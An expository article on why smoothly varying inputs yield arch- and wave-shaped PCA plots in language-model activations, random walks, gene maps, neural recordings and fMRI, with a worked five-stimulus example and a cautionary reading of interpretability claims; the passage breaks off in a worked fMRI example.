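# Activation curves produced by smoothly varying stimulus sets

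## How a series of similar inputs becomes a curve

A neural network turns each input into long lists of numbers, which researchers often treat as points in space when they study what the network has learned. They commonly feed the network a series of inputs in which one quantity changes step by step, average the network's responses at each step, and plot the averages in two or three dimensions. The points often fall along a smooth curve, in the order of the series. Researchers have reported such curves in language models for numbers, years, ages, temperatures and character counts. Archaeologists, ecologists and psychologists had found the same shapes decades earlier in data that involved no neural network. What researchers can conclude about a network from such a curve is open to dispute, because neighbouring inputs usually resemble each other, and that resemblance is enough to produce the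 curve.

### From a sentence to a point

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. It first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single digits. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each token position has a running vector of several thousand numbers, called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to that vector. An activation is the vector that the network produces at a given layer for a given input or token, such as the residual stream at one token after one layer. An activation with 4,096 entries is a point in a space with 4,096 axes.

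*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) used sentences such as "The number [N] is a quantity" and put 26 values into the slot, from 1 to 1,000. A fixed sentence with a slot is called a template. Filling the slot with each value in turn produces a sweep, a set of inputs in which one thing changes step by step while the rest is meant to stay fixed. The sweep variable is the quantity that the experimenter changes and later uses to label the points, which here is N.

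The rest of the input seldom stays entirely fixed. Going from 9 to 10 adds a digit, and in some models it also adds a token. Llama-3-8B handles 25 of the 26 values as single tokens, while Mistral-7B splits all of them. A nuisance variable is anything that changes along with the sweep variable but isn't the object of study, such as the digit count here. A crossed design separates the two by combining every value of the sweep variable with every value of the nuisance variable. This is impossible for a number and its digit count in ordinary numerals, but easy for a number and the sentence around it. Cacioli, for example, ran all 26 values through five sentence frames.

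Averaging the five activations for N = 20 then gives one point, the class mean for 20. A class mean is the average of all activations with the same label. Averaging weakens what is peculiar to one sentence and keeps what the sentences for 20 have in common, including any nuisance variable they share. It also hides how spread out the individual activations are. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026), which applies the same averaging to ordered labels, warns that class means can line up along one direction while the individual tokens behind them lie in scattered or separate clumps.

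Data with 4,096 axes can't be plotted directly, so the last step is principal component analysis (PCA). Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best*, give the usual definition, in which the first principal component is the unit-length direction that captures the most variance, the second is the direction at right angles to it that captures the most of the remaining variance, and so on. A point's coordinate along a component is its score, and the familiar plot shows each point's first score against its second.

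Kantamneni and Tegmark applied the method to GPT-J, an older open model, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025). They ran the model on the integers up to 360 and collected the residual stream after the first layer for each one. The first principal component of these activations jumped at 100, and they concluded that GPT-J represents three-digit integers separately. For anyone looking for a smooth axis of magnitude, the jump reflects a nuisance variable, the number of digits.

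### Three claims behind one plot

Researchers often use a plot of class means on a curve to support three claims at once, but each needs its own evidence. The weakest is decodability, which means that a simple function, called a probe, can recover the label from the activation. The second, geometric claim is that the class means lie on a curve in the order of the sweep. The strongest is that the network has a dedicated variable, a quantity that it computes and that its later components use to produce behaviour.

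Decodability can be very easy to achieve. Cacioli's linear probe for the logarithm of N fitted perfectly, with R² = 1.0 at every layer, because, as he points out, it had 4,096 dimensions and only 26 points to fit. A linear function with that much freedom can generally fit any 26 labels, including shuffled ones.

The curve usually describes the points accurately, and a second researcher using the same model and sentences would find the class means at the same coordinates. Inferring a dedicated variable from the curve is more doubtful. Testing that inference requires a causal intervention, which means changing an activation inside the network and measuring the effect on its output.

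Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied a task in which the curve looked like an obvious candidate for what the model uses to compare numbers. They asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, for the larger of two two-digit numbers. At layer 13, the activations for the first number lie on a visible curve in the first and third principal components. The team copied parts of an activation from one prompt into another. When the source prompt compares 60 with 10 and the receiving prompt compares 3 with 10, a successful copy makes the model answer 3. The copy transfers the information that the first number is larger, and the model then gives whichever number comes first in its own prompt.

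Copying only the coordinate along one straight direction clearly affected the answer. The model does seem to use a magnitude here, but it can compare magnitudes using a single linear coordinate, whether or not the activations form a curve. Hindupur and colleagues claim that this direction is sufficient to change the answer, and they leave open whether the model can reach the same result in other ways. They also limit the finding to comparison, since arithmetic or cyclic concepts such as weekdays may well depend on more of the curve.

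Cacioli reports a different mismatch, between how strong the ordered geometry is at a layer and how much pushing activations along it changes the model's output. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, he pushed activations along the magnitude direction and recorded how much the model's comparisons shifted. At layer 5, where the ordered geometry was modest, the push had 4.07 times the effect of a push in a random direction. At layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was 1.22. These results are suggestive at most, because even at layer 5 the shift was only 2.8 percentage points, the direction came from the probe that fits anything, and later layers could use magnitude in a way that a push along one line does not affect.

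His results for durations and distances raise a related doubt about behaviour. The class means for these quantities were ordered about as well as those for numbers, yet Llama and Mistral scored at chance (47% to 50%) when he asked them which of two was larger. Mixed units complicate that comparison, since a model may represent duration well but fail to convert hours into minutes.

### Why fading similarity produces waves

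PCA scores depend only on the dot products between the centred class means (each with the overall mean subtracted). Let X be the table with these centred means as its rows, and let G be the square table XXᵀ. The entry of G for stimuli i and j is the dot product of their two rows, which measures how similar the two activations are. An eigenvector of G is a list of numbers, one per stimulus, that multiplication by G only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, scaled to unit length and multiplied by the square root of that eigenvalue, gives the scores on the first principal component. The next eigenvector gives the scores on the next component in the same way. Two networks with the same G therefore produce the same plot, up to a reflection, even if they have nothing else in common.

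Suppose that the similarity of two activations depends only on the distance d between their sweep values, and decreases as d grows. This function is the similarity kernel, s(d). The first component is the list of scores u, with mean zero and fixed length, that maximises the sum of s(|i − j|) · uᵢ · uⱼ over all pairs. Because s is largest for close neighbours, the sum is larger when neighbours have similar scores, so the scores in the maximising list change slowly along the sweep. They cannot all be equal, since centring makes them sum to zero. The slowest-changing list that remains starts positive at one end, finishes negative at the other and crosses zero once.

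The second component must also change slowly and be uncorrelated with the first, so it is high at both ends of the sweep and low in the middle. Plotting it against the first component gives the arch, or horseshoe. The third component crosses zero three times and looks like an S on its side.

A short calculation shows why these slow lists are close to sine and cosine waves. Imagine a sweep without ends and apply the kernel to the wave cos(ky), where the wavenumber k says how fast the wave oscillates. For a point x and a neighbour at y = x + h,

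cos(kx + kh) = cos(kx) cos(kh) − sin(kx) sin(kh).

The kernel has the same value at h and at −h, so the sine terms cancel in the sum over all neighbours, leaving cos(kx) multiplied by the sum of s(|h|) cos(kh). The wave keeps its shape, so it is an eigenvector, and the sum multiplying it is its eigenvalue. For the exponential kernel s(d) = e^(−d/σ), the eigenvalue is 2σ/(1 + σ²k²). It falls as k rises, so PCA lists the slow waves first.

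*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) proves the result for labels on a ring and for the exponential kernel on a line with two ends. The similarities there come from how often words occur together in text, but the proof uses only the kernel. Any two of the components plotted against each other give a Lissajous curve, the figure traced when two coordinates are sine or cosine waves of different frequency. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) derives the same family of curves for a purely random walk in many dimensions.

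The waves are slightly distorted at the ends. Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods*, analyzed equally spaced points on a line of length 1 with an exponential kernel. The first component follows sin(3.67(x − ½)) and the second, up to a constant, follows cos(6.39(x − ½)). A sine peaks when its argument reaches π/2 ≈ 1.57, but the argument here reaches 3.67/2 ≈ 1.84, so the first component bends back over roughly the last 7% of the sweep at each end. It is therefore close to monotone, but not strictly so.

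The kernel's reach determines how far the ends of the curve fold in. For a line running from −1 to 1, Karkada and colleagues give the wavenumber of the first component as k = π − arctan(σk), where the reach σ is the distance over which similarity drops to about 37%. When σ is large, k approaches π/2 and the component is monotone. k approaches π when σ is very small, and the sine then returns to zero at both ends, so the tips of the arch curl inwards and put the two extremes of the sweep near the centre of the plot.

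Diaconis and colleagues took 669 roll-call votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005, counted how often each pair of members disagreed, and mapped the members with multidimensional scaling, a close relative of PCA that starts from distances. The map showed two horseshoes, one for each party. Position along them mostly agreed with independent ratings of how liberal each member was, so the ordering reflected real political differences. The fading of similarity along a single left–right scale explains the bend without a second political dimension. The map also showed the folding at the ends, with the most extreme members slightly inside the tips.

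*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* gives a toy example in which the same shapes arise for a different reason. Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump over time, z(t), but with its own small delay τ. Each response is then approximately z(t) + τz′(t), where z′ is the slope of the bump, and the next term of the expansion adds the slope of z′. PCA returns the bump and these successive slopes as separate components, each with one more wiggle than the last, even though the data contain only one signal.

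Whether a particular network has a kernel of the right form has to be measured. For the number sweep, Cacioli found that differences in log N explained 83% to 88% of the variation in distance between class means at the best layers of Llama, while differences in N itself explained 14% to 32%. The mechanism should therefore apply with log N as the coordinate, with 10 and 20 about as far apart as 100 and 200. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (2025) shows wave-like principal components for the number embeddings (the vectors that enter the first layer) of several models, but little regularity for OLMo 2 32B. Ordered labels are not enough for PCA to produce waves; the embeddings must also have the right similarities.

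When a series of similar inputs produces a curve with wave-shaped components, a linear probe can also decode the sweep value, because a straight ramp is a sum of sine waves and the probe can rebuild it from those components. Karkada and colleagues prove for their ring model that the probe's squared error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/r, where r is the number of components it can use. The arch and the successful probe both result from the same similarity structure, so finding both adds little support for a dedicated variable.

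### Five stimuli, worked in full

The effect shows up in an example small enough to check by hand. It uses six random directions in activation space, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others. Stimulus 1 activates directions 1 and 2, stimulus 2 activates directions 2 and 3, and so on up to stimulus 5, which activates directions 5 and 6. Each stimulus shares one direction with each neighbour and none with the other stimuli.

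The dot product of a stimulus with itself is 2, with a neighbour 1, and with anything further away 0:

```
2  1  0  0  0
1  2  1  0  0
0  1  2  1  0
0  0  1  2  1
0  0  0  1  2
```

Subtracting the overall mean from every activation changes this table in a simple way: from each entry one takes away the mean of its row and the mean of its column, and adds back the mean of the whole table. The row means are 0.6, 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, and the overall mean is 0.72. The top left entry becomes 2 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.72 = 1.52, and the full result is:

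```
 1.52   0.32  -0.68  -0.68  -0.48
 0.32   1.12   0.12  -0.88  -0.68
-0.68   0.12   1.12   0.12  -0.68
-0.68  -0.88   0.12   1.12   0.32
-0.48  -0.68  -0.68   0.32   1.52
```

Multiplying this table by the list (1, 1, 0, −1, −1) returns (3, 3, 0, −3, −3). The list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 3. The other non-zero eigenvalues are 2.12, 1 and 0.28, and all four add up to 6.4, the total variance in these units. The scores on the leading components are:

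| Stimulus | First component | Second component | Third component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.20 | −0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | −1.02 | 0 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | −0.87 | 0.71 | −0.50 |
| Share of variance | 47% | 33% | 16% |

The first component never rises from stimulus 1 to stimulus 5, the second is an arch, and the third is a coarse S. The arch plot captures 80% of the variance. None of the six directions encodes order, though. Each represents either one stimulus or a pair of neighbouring stimuli, and renumbering the directions would not change these results.

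The activations contain hardly any information about long-range distance either. The squared distance between neighbours is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2, and between any other pair it is 4, so stimulus 1 is as far from stimulus 3 as from stimulus 5. In the two-dimensional plot, these distances are 1.93 and 1.73, which puts stimulus 1 nearer to the far end of the sweep than to the middle. The order visible in the plot comes from the overlaps between neighbouring stimuli.

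A probe can recover the stimulus number exactly from these five points. The first component alone accounts for 90% of the variation in stimulus number, and adding the third accounts for the rest. In terms of the original directions, the weights 0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 2.5 produce the outputs 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. But the weights 0, 3, −2, 7, −5 and 9 produce 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4 from the same activations, also exactly. The probe's success therefore shows that the stimuli are distinguishable. Nothing in this construction computes or reads position, so the activations form a curve and position can be decoded from them without a dedicated variable.

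The scores at the two ends are tied because the kernel has a short reach, and the folding is easier to see in a longer sweep. With eleven stimuli built the same way, the scores on the first component are in the proportions 0.5, 0.87, 1, 0.87, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −0.87, −1, −0.87, −0.5. Stimuli 1 and 5 get the same score, so sorting the stimuli by the first component would give the wrong order, even though the overlaps between neighbours are regular.

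### How much two components hold without any structure

With only a few class means, two components account for a large share of the variance whatever the data are like. Suppose that k class means have no structure, in the sense that every pair is the same distance apart. After centring, they vary equally in k − 1 dimensions, so any two components account for 2/(k − 1) of the variance. For five means this baseline is 50%, compared with the 80% in the example. It is 67% for four means and 100% for three, since three points always lie in a plane. For twelve labels it is 18%, and for Cacioli's 26 values it is 8%.

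Unstructured class means from a real experiment will usually fall somewhat above the baseline. The distances between them differ by chance, and PCA orders components by variance, so the leading components capture the chance excess. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein saw this in simulations where the theory predicted equal variance in every direction, but the measured variances still decreased from one component to the next.

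In a long sweep, the first two components would hold very little of the variance if the class means were unstructured, only 1% for 201 means. They hold much more when similarity fades along the sweep. Under the exponential kernel that Diaconis and colleagues analysed, their joint share approaches about 70% as the number of points grows. A large share in a long sweep therefore rules out unstructured class means, but a smooth kernel would also produce one in a network with no dedicated variable for the quantity on the axis.

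## Random walks, gene maps and neural recordings

Resemblance between neighbouring data points is enough to produce waves and arches in PCA plots. A random walk is the simplest example, because it has no destination and no hidden quantity that could explain its path. Geneticists have interpreted such waves as traces of ancient migrations, and machine-learning researchers have interpreted an arch as a sign that a process was moving towards a destination.

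### Random walks

A random walk starts at some point and adds an independent random step at each moment, so that x_t = x_(t−1) + ξ_t. The steps average to zero and are equally likely in every direction. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein worked out what PCA does to such a walk when the space has many more dimensions than the walk has steps. The positions and step number correspond to the class means and sweep variable in a sweep.

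Two random directions in a space of 10,000 dimensions are almost at right angles. The dot product of two random steps of length 1 is typically about 0.01, so it does little harm to treat it as zero. The positions after s and t steps have in common all the steps up to the earlier of the two. Their dot product is therefore the smaller of s and t, and their squared distance is |s − t|. Positions move apart at a regular rate, and PCA returns slow waves, as it does for any sweep in which similarity fades with distance. In a long walk of n steps, the score of position t on component k is proportional to

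(1/k) · cos(πkt/n),

and the component's share of the variance is 6/(π²k²). That gives 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third. The first 12 components together hold about 95%, although the steps themselves spread evenly over thousands of directions.

Any two of these cosines plotted against each other trace a Lissajous curve. The first component moves across its range without reversing. Because cos(2θ) = 2cos²(θ) − 1, the second component plotted against the first is an exact parabola that turns at the midpoint of the walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein checked the formulas on a simulated walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions. The predicted and simulated scores mostly differed by less than the width of the lines in their plot.

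A jagged path becomes smooth in the plot because PCA fits its directions to the steps themselves. For example, the direction from the start of the walk to its end is the sum of all the steps. In a walk of n steps, each contributes equally to that sum, so each has the same small overlap with it, about 1/√n of the step's length. Along this direction, a walk of 1,000 unit steps advances by about 0.03 at every step and covers about 32 in total, at an almost constant pace. Such a direction always exists when there are more dimensions than steps.

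The result holds for any kind of step with zero mean and finite variance, as long as the steps spread over many more directions than the walk has steps. The curves kept their shapes but became noisier when Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein used only 1,000 dimensions for 1,000 steps and drew the steps from an uneven distribution. In a long walk with constant drift, the first component follows the drift and the others behave as before.

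A pull towards a fixed point has a larger effect, because it limits how long each step influences the walk's later position. Suppose each step also moves the walk back by a fraction α of its distance from the origin. The walk first spreads out like a free one. After roughly 1/(α(2 − α)) steps, the pull balances the random steps, and the walk wanders at a nearly fixed distance from the origin. With α = 0.0001, a simulation of 1,000 steps looked almost identical to a free walk. With α = 0.1, that influence lasts about five steps, and the curves were unrecognisable. The theoretical components are still waves, but the leading ones have nearly equal variance, so they mix at random. A recognisable arch therefore indicates that neighbouring points stay similar over a good part of the sweep.

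Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein studied this because researchers had begun to plot the training of neural networks this way, with all of a network's parameters at one moment as a single point. Earlier work had noted that the first two components held most of the variance. The expected share for a pure random walk is 76%, so a large share alone is not evidence that training follows a simple path. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein recorded the roughly 25 million parameters of ResNet-50-v2, an image classifier, over stretches of 1,500 training steps. The curves from the middle of training strongly resembled the Lissajous curves of a random walk, yet the network was learning, and it ended with a validation accuracy of 71%. Its first component held more variance than a random walk would give it, as one would expect if the parameters kept moving in a consistent direction.

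Researchers have misread such plots. In follow-up work on networks trained to do modular addition, a team ran a sampler that explores the parameter settings around a trained network in small noisy steps. Every large-scale measurement indicated that the sampler had settled, but a plot of the top two components showed a striking geometric shape, so the team concluded that the sampler must still be drifting in some hidden directions. One of them later ran PCA on a plain random walk and recognised the shape. Other researchers have used plots of activations from layer to layer to describe one behaviour that develops with depth and another that peaks in the middle layers and then fades. These descriptions match the first two cosines, and both patterns would also appear in a residual stream to which every layer adds an unrelated vector.

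Some arches can be informative. When a process goes through distinct stages, the second component may turn near the midpoint of the process's development, even if that is far from the midpoint in time. Researchers tracking networks through training have seen such alignments in several systems, but the general claim is still a conjecture with a partial proof.

A turn that isn't at the middle of the sweep indicates that change was faster in one part than in another, but it can occur without distinct stages. If the steps of a pure random walk shrink exponentially, to a tenth of their initial length by the end, the second component turns about a quarter of the way through. Shrinking steps are common in training, and Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that the full training paths of their linear model and of ResNet-50-v2 resembled a random walk of this kind. To call the turn a stage, a researcher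 needs another measurement that changes at the same point.

Economists face the same problem with long series such as prices or output, which often wander like random walks. They use factor analysis to look for a few common causes behind many series. Onatski and Wang (2021) also point out in *Spurious Factor Analysis* that after the leading components are removed, the remainders often no longer appear to wander in standard tests. This makes it look as though a few factors are behind most of the wandering. It probably happens because the leading components contain the slow cosine waves, so removing them removes the slow part of every series, whether or not the series have anything in common.

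Onatski and Wang recommend comparing the analysis of the levels with an analysis of the differences, meaning the changes from one moment to the next. The differences of a random walk are its independent steps, so the dominant slow waves disappear. The equivalent for an activation sweep is to subtract each class mean from the next one and run PCA on the results. This removes the curve only when the steps are unrelated. If a walk has momentum, so that each step keeps 90% of the previous one and adds new noise, neighbouring differences still resemble each other and behave like the walk with a pull of α = 0.1. Similarly, a sweep in which similarity fades very smoothly can keep its curve after differencing, with or without a dedicated variable.

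### Gene maps

From the late 1970s, the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues used PCA to summarise how the frequencies of gene variants differ between human populations. They drew one map per component and shaded each place by its score on that component. The maps showed broad gradients and waves across whole continents, which the team interpreted as signatures of particular migrations. This interpretation was influential but disputed, partly because nobody had worked out what such maps would look like without a migration.

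Novembre and Stephens (2008), in *Interpreting principal component analyses of spatial population genetic variation*, supplied the missing comparison by simulating a square habitat of 31 by 31 local populations. Migrants moved between populations at the same constant rate everywhere, with no expansion into new territory and no preferred direction of migration. The only spatial pattern came from isolation by distance, in which nearby populations are more genetically alike because they exchange more migrants. They analyzed 500 variable positions in the genome, sampled from a grid of 15 by 15 populations.

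The simulated maps showed the same features that had prompted historical explanations. The first component was a gradient across the habitat, and the second was another gradient at right angles to it. The third usually looked like a saddle, with two opposite corners high and the other two low, and the fourth looked like a mound or a bowl. These patterns are two-dimensional versions of the waves produced by a one-dimensional sweep. Multiplying a north–south gradient by an east–west gradient gives the saddle, and adding a north–south arch to an east–west arch gives the mound. JPEG uses the same family of patterns to compress pictures because they closely approximate the principal components of ordinary images.

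Novembre and Stephens repeated the simulation ten times with independent histories. The angle of the first gradient varied by chance between runs, because no direction has an advantage on a square. Even so, the maps of the first two components were roughly equivalent in about 10 of the 45 pairs of runs, and four of the ten runs had a gradient between north-west and south-east. Two species could therefore have gradients at the same angle without sharing a history, although a geneticist comparing them might suspect that they did.

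Statistical significance doesn't show how many separate influences produced a set of components. Novembre and Stephens took 50 individuals and 1,000 genetic positions from a simulated line of 100 populations and applied a standard test for the number of meaningful components. The test accepted 12 of a possible 49 at the 5% level. It correctly rejected the hypothesis that the individuals were an unstructured sample, because isolation by distance is a real structure. But one constant process had produced all 12 components, so it would have been wrong to count them as 12 separate influences.

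The horseshoe also appears in genetic data from wild birds. Greenish warblers live in a ring around the Tibetan plateau, but the two populations that meet in Siberia don't interbreed, so genetically the ring is a line. Novembre and Stephens reanalysed 62 genetic markers from these warblers and found a clear arch. The first component followed a bird's position along the line, and the second followed its distance from the middle. The third had no clear relation to geography and mainly separated birds within eastern Siberia. In theory it should be a wave that crosses zero three times, but noise tends to hide the higher waves when there are so few markers and birds, as it did in small simulations.

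In the warblers, the first component reflected a bird's actual place in the ring, which its genes reveal, and the second was a function of that same place. Association studies, which search for gene variants that are more common in people with a disease, have to correct for ancestry. Researchers often do this by including principal components in the statistical model. Because later components are often curved functions of the earlier ones, Novembre and Stephens suggest that squares and other non-linear functions of the first few could supplement or replace the later components.

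The migrations may still have happened, but their argument means the maps are not specific evidence for them, because constant local exchange would also produce gradients and waves. The simulations were deliberately simple, to find out how little is needed to create the patterns. Later simulations of actual expansions showed that the maps are even harder to interpret. In some of them, the main gradient ran at right angles to the direction of the expansion, probably because some variants become common by chance at the moving front and are carried forward with it. This leaves sharply different neighbouring sectors along the front. So even a reader who knows that an expansion took place can get its direction wrong from the map.

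Geneticists have also tried to correct the maps. In *Correcting Principal Component Maps for Effects of Spatial Autocorrelation*, Frichot, Schoville and colleagues (2012) combined PCA with kriging, a statistical method that models how the similarity of two measurements depends on the distance between them. They aimed to attribute part of the variation to distance and look for population structure in the rest. This correction depends on how accurately it models the effect of distance. A real gradient that fades smoothly looks much like isolation by distance, so the model may attribute it to distance. Subtracting a fitted similarity kernel from a network's activations could likewise remove a smooth quantity that the network uses.

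### Neural recordings

Neuroscientists often record hundreds of neurons at once and use PCA to summarise the activity as a few time courses. The leading components frequently oscillate, but this need not mean that the population has a rhythm. Shinn's *Phantom oscillations in principal component analysis* (2023) shows that smoothness and shifts in time or space, both very common in data, can produce such waves. Commenting on that work, Dyer and Kording note that methods such as PCA optimise particular statistical features of the data, and that the result need not agree with the most intuitive explanation.

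Smoothness has the same effect in neural recordings as in a random walk. If every neuron's activity is independent noise and the analyst averages it over a short sliding window, as is usual before PCA, nearby moments share some of the same noise. Across many neurons, the similarity of two moments then depends only on the time between them. PCA returns sine and cosine waves, even though no neuron oscillates and the neurons are unrelated.

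Suppose every neuron responds with the same bump of activity, f, shifted by its arrival time τ, as in the earlier example of neurons with small delays, but the arrival times are spread evenly over the whole recording. The similarity of the moments t and t′ is the average of f(t − τ) · f(t′ − τ) over the neurons. Moving both moments by the same amount just exchanges one set of neurons for another, so this average depends only on t − t′, and the components are again waves.

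The waves can suggest rhythms that aren't in the recording. For example, suppose an animal repeats a movement every two seconds. Each neuron fires in a single burst per cycle, shaped like a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds, and the bursts of the whole population cover the cycle evenly. The first two components are a sine and a cosine with a period of two seconds, and together they hold 39% of the variance. Plotted against each other, they form a circle that the population goes round once per cycle, which is a fair description of the sequence. The next two components hold 29% and have a period of one second, although nothing in the recording repeats every second. The faster wave appears because PCA builds the narrow bursts by adding broad waves together, which takes more than one wave.

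A researcher cannot always tell the two causes apart from the components. If the sliding window applied to pure noise has the same shape as the burst, the noise and the orderly sequence produce the same table of similarities between moments, so their components have the same shapes and shares of variance. The researcher can still tell them apart by comparing repetitions in single neurons. In the sequence, each neuron fires at the same point of every cycle, while in the noise its peaks move from one cycle to the next.

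Validating the components on a held-out half of the neurons doesn't solve the problem, because that half has the same smoothness or the same spread of delays and so yields the same waves. The finding then appears to replicate, much as the gene maps resembled each other across independent histories. It is more useful to shift each neuron's time course by its own random amount, wrapping the end round to the beginning, and compare the results. This preserves each neuron's smoothness but destroys any particular timing between neurons. If the waves still appear and explain similar shares of variance, they don't depend on how the neurons coordinate their activity.

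The comparison also applies to language models, with one difference. A network without added randomness returns the same activation each time it gets the same prompt, so repeating a prompt can't reveal noise. The nearest equivalent is to use new prompts for the same sweep value. These can show that the class means are stable, but if they are related to each other in the same way as the old prompts, the curve will be stable for that reason alone.

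### Recent work on transformers

Some researchers who use PCA on transformers now take these results into account. Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, note that the PCA of time series "requires care" and cite Shinn as well as Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein. They then use PCA to study how small transformers change during training, and their work is a good example of how to support an interpretation with evidence beyond the curve itself.

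In Carroll and colleagues' experiment, each input is a sequence of number pairs generated by a hidden linear rule, plus noise. The transformer has to infer the rule from the earlier pairs and predict the next value. In all but one training run, the rules come from a fixed set, whose size varies between runs from one to 32,768. The remaining run draws a new rule for every sequence. A network could reasonably memorise the set and work out which of its rules fits best, or use ridge regression, a standard method that estimates a rule from the examples and also works for rules outside the set. Carroll and colleagues described each saved stage of each network by its predictions on the same 512 sequences, and ran PCA on all the networks together.

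For sets of intermediate size, the paths bend towards ridge regression before they turn towards memorisation. PCA tends to produce a bend from any gradual process, so the shape alone would be weak evidence. But Carroll and colleagues also calculated what each ideal strategy would predict for the same sequences and added those two points to the plot, without including them in the PCA. PCA could have produced a bend in any direction, but this one pointed towards ridge regression, and it depended on the size of the set of rules. On sequences with unfamiliar rules, the error of these networks first fell and later rose again, as it should if a general method gives way to memorised rules. Direct distances between the networks' predictions and those of the two strategies, which don't involve PCA, supported the same account. The first two components held only 27.5% of the variance, but the argument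 rests on the location of the known strategies and on the errors.

In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) study a series of vectors that is smooth by construction. Cramming means adjusting a single input vector until a frozen language model, given only that vector, reproduces a whole text. In the progressive version, the model first has to reproduce one token, then two, then three, and so on. Each search starts from the previous solution, so neighbouring vectors are close together. They applied PCA to the series and found that 30 to 100 components explain 99% of its variance, in spaces with 2,048 to 4,096 dimensions.

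Whether 30 to 100 components is a small number depends on the comparison. A random walk needs only about 60 to reach 99% of the variance, regardless of the number of dimensions, as long as it far exceeds the number of steps. The last column of the table gives the random-walk formula's value for a walk as long as the average text each model reproduced.

| Model | Tokens reproduced | Components for 99% of variance | Same for a random walk |
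|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 214 | 31 | 57 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 335 | 33 | 59 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 430 | 50 | 60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,438 | 83 | 61 |

The path for Llama, the largest model, takes up more dimensions than a random walk would. In one example of 1,000 tokens, its first two components explained 65.7% of the variance, compared with 76% for a long random walk. The paths for the three smaller models take up fewer dimensions than a random walk, but this doesn't show that they follow a simple structure. Tarasov and colleagues describe a path that alternates between long runs of small moves and occasional leaps. A few leaps can account for much of the variance even if their directions are random, and the random-walk formula assumes steps of similar length. A closer comparison would add up the actual steps in shuffled order. The shuffled path keeps the length and direction of every step,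 so whatever dimensionality it shares with the original doesn't depend on token order.

The number of components also changes with the settings of the search. For Llama, on a smaller set of texts, it rose from 74 to 187 when the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, went from 0.1 to 1.0. For SmolLM2, it fell from 33 to 2.4 when the search added 128 tokens at a time instead of one. The search reproduced 335 tokens on average in that experiment, so each text had only a handful of vectors, too few to vary in many dimensions.

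Tarasov and colleagues attribute the low dimensionality to the path of the search. When they started from the same point with different learning rates, they reached equally good vectors that were far apart and almost at right angles to each other. This suggests that the vectors that work are spread widely, and that each search follows only a narrow path through them. They also rebuilt the vectors from a limited number of components to test how many the language model needs. Near-perfect reproduction of the text took substantially more than the 83 components that hold 99% of the variance for Llama. The errors clustered at the beginning of the text, often at the first token, and a wrong first token throws off everything the model generates after it. Some of the information the model uses therefore lies in the last 1% of the variance, which a plot of the leading components leaves out.

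## Trial order in brain imaging

In many brain-imaging experiments, researchers want to compare the content of stimuli, but the order of the trials can determine which stimuli appear similar. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) worked out how this happens in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). They also showed that pure noise can reproduce most of the structure seen in a real brain region.

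They examined representational similarity analysis. In this method, a researcher estimates a pattern of brain activity for each stimulus or task condition and calculates how similar each pair of patterns is, usually by correlating them. The researcher can then plot the table of similarities in two or three dimensions, or compare it with the table that a theory predicts.

### The bias in the regression formula

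An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen in thousands of small blocks of tissue, called voxels. When neurons in a voxel become active, the signal peaks about six seconds later and typically lasts more than twelve seconds. Trials often follow each other faster than that, so the response to one trial is still under way when the next begins. The noise also changes slowly, so a measurement that is too high by chance is usually followed by others that are too high.

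Researchers separate the overlapping responses with a regression model:

Y = Xβ + ε

Y holds the measurements, with one row per moment and one column per voxel. Each column of X, the design matrix, gives the expected time course of the response to one condition, based on when its trials took place. Each row of β is the unknown activity pattern for one condition, and ε is noise. The least-squares estimate of β is (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, and substituting the model for Y gives

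β̂ = β + (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀε.

The noise term averages to zero over many repetitions of the experiment, so each estimated pattern is right on average. The similarities between the patterns are not, because they contain products of noise with noise. Let U be the covariance of the true responses between conditions, and Σ the covariance of the noise between moments. If the noise is independent of the true responses, the two contributions add up:

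cov(β̂) = U + (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀΣX(XᵀX)⁻¹.

The second term, the bias, depends only on trial timing and the properties of the noise, so it would be the same even if the brain region represented nothing about the task. If the noise is white, meaning independent from moment to moment with variance σ², the bias reduces to σ²(XᵀX)⁻¹. Even then, it links different conditions whenever their expected responses overlap.

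Replacing correlations with distances doesn't remove the bias. If B is the bias term, noise adds Bᵢᵢ + Bⱼⱼ − 2Bᵢⱼ per voxel to the expected squared distance between conditions i and j, and that amount can differ from pair to pair.

### Three conditions in a fixed order

Suppose that an experiment repeats three conditions, always in the order A, B, C, with a long pause after each C. In convenient units, each column of X has length 1, neighbouring columns have a dot product of 0.5, and the columns for A and C don't overlap. XᵀX and its inverse are then:

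```
1.0  0.5  0.0         1.5  -1.0   0.5
0.5  1.0  0.5        -1.0   2.0  -1.0
0.0  0.5  1.0         0.5  -1.0   1.5
```

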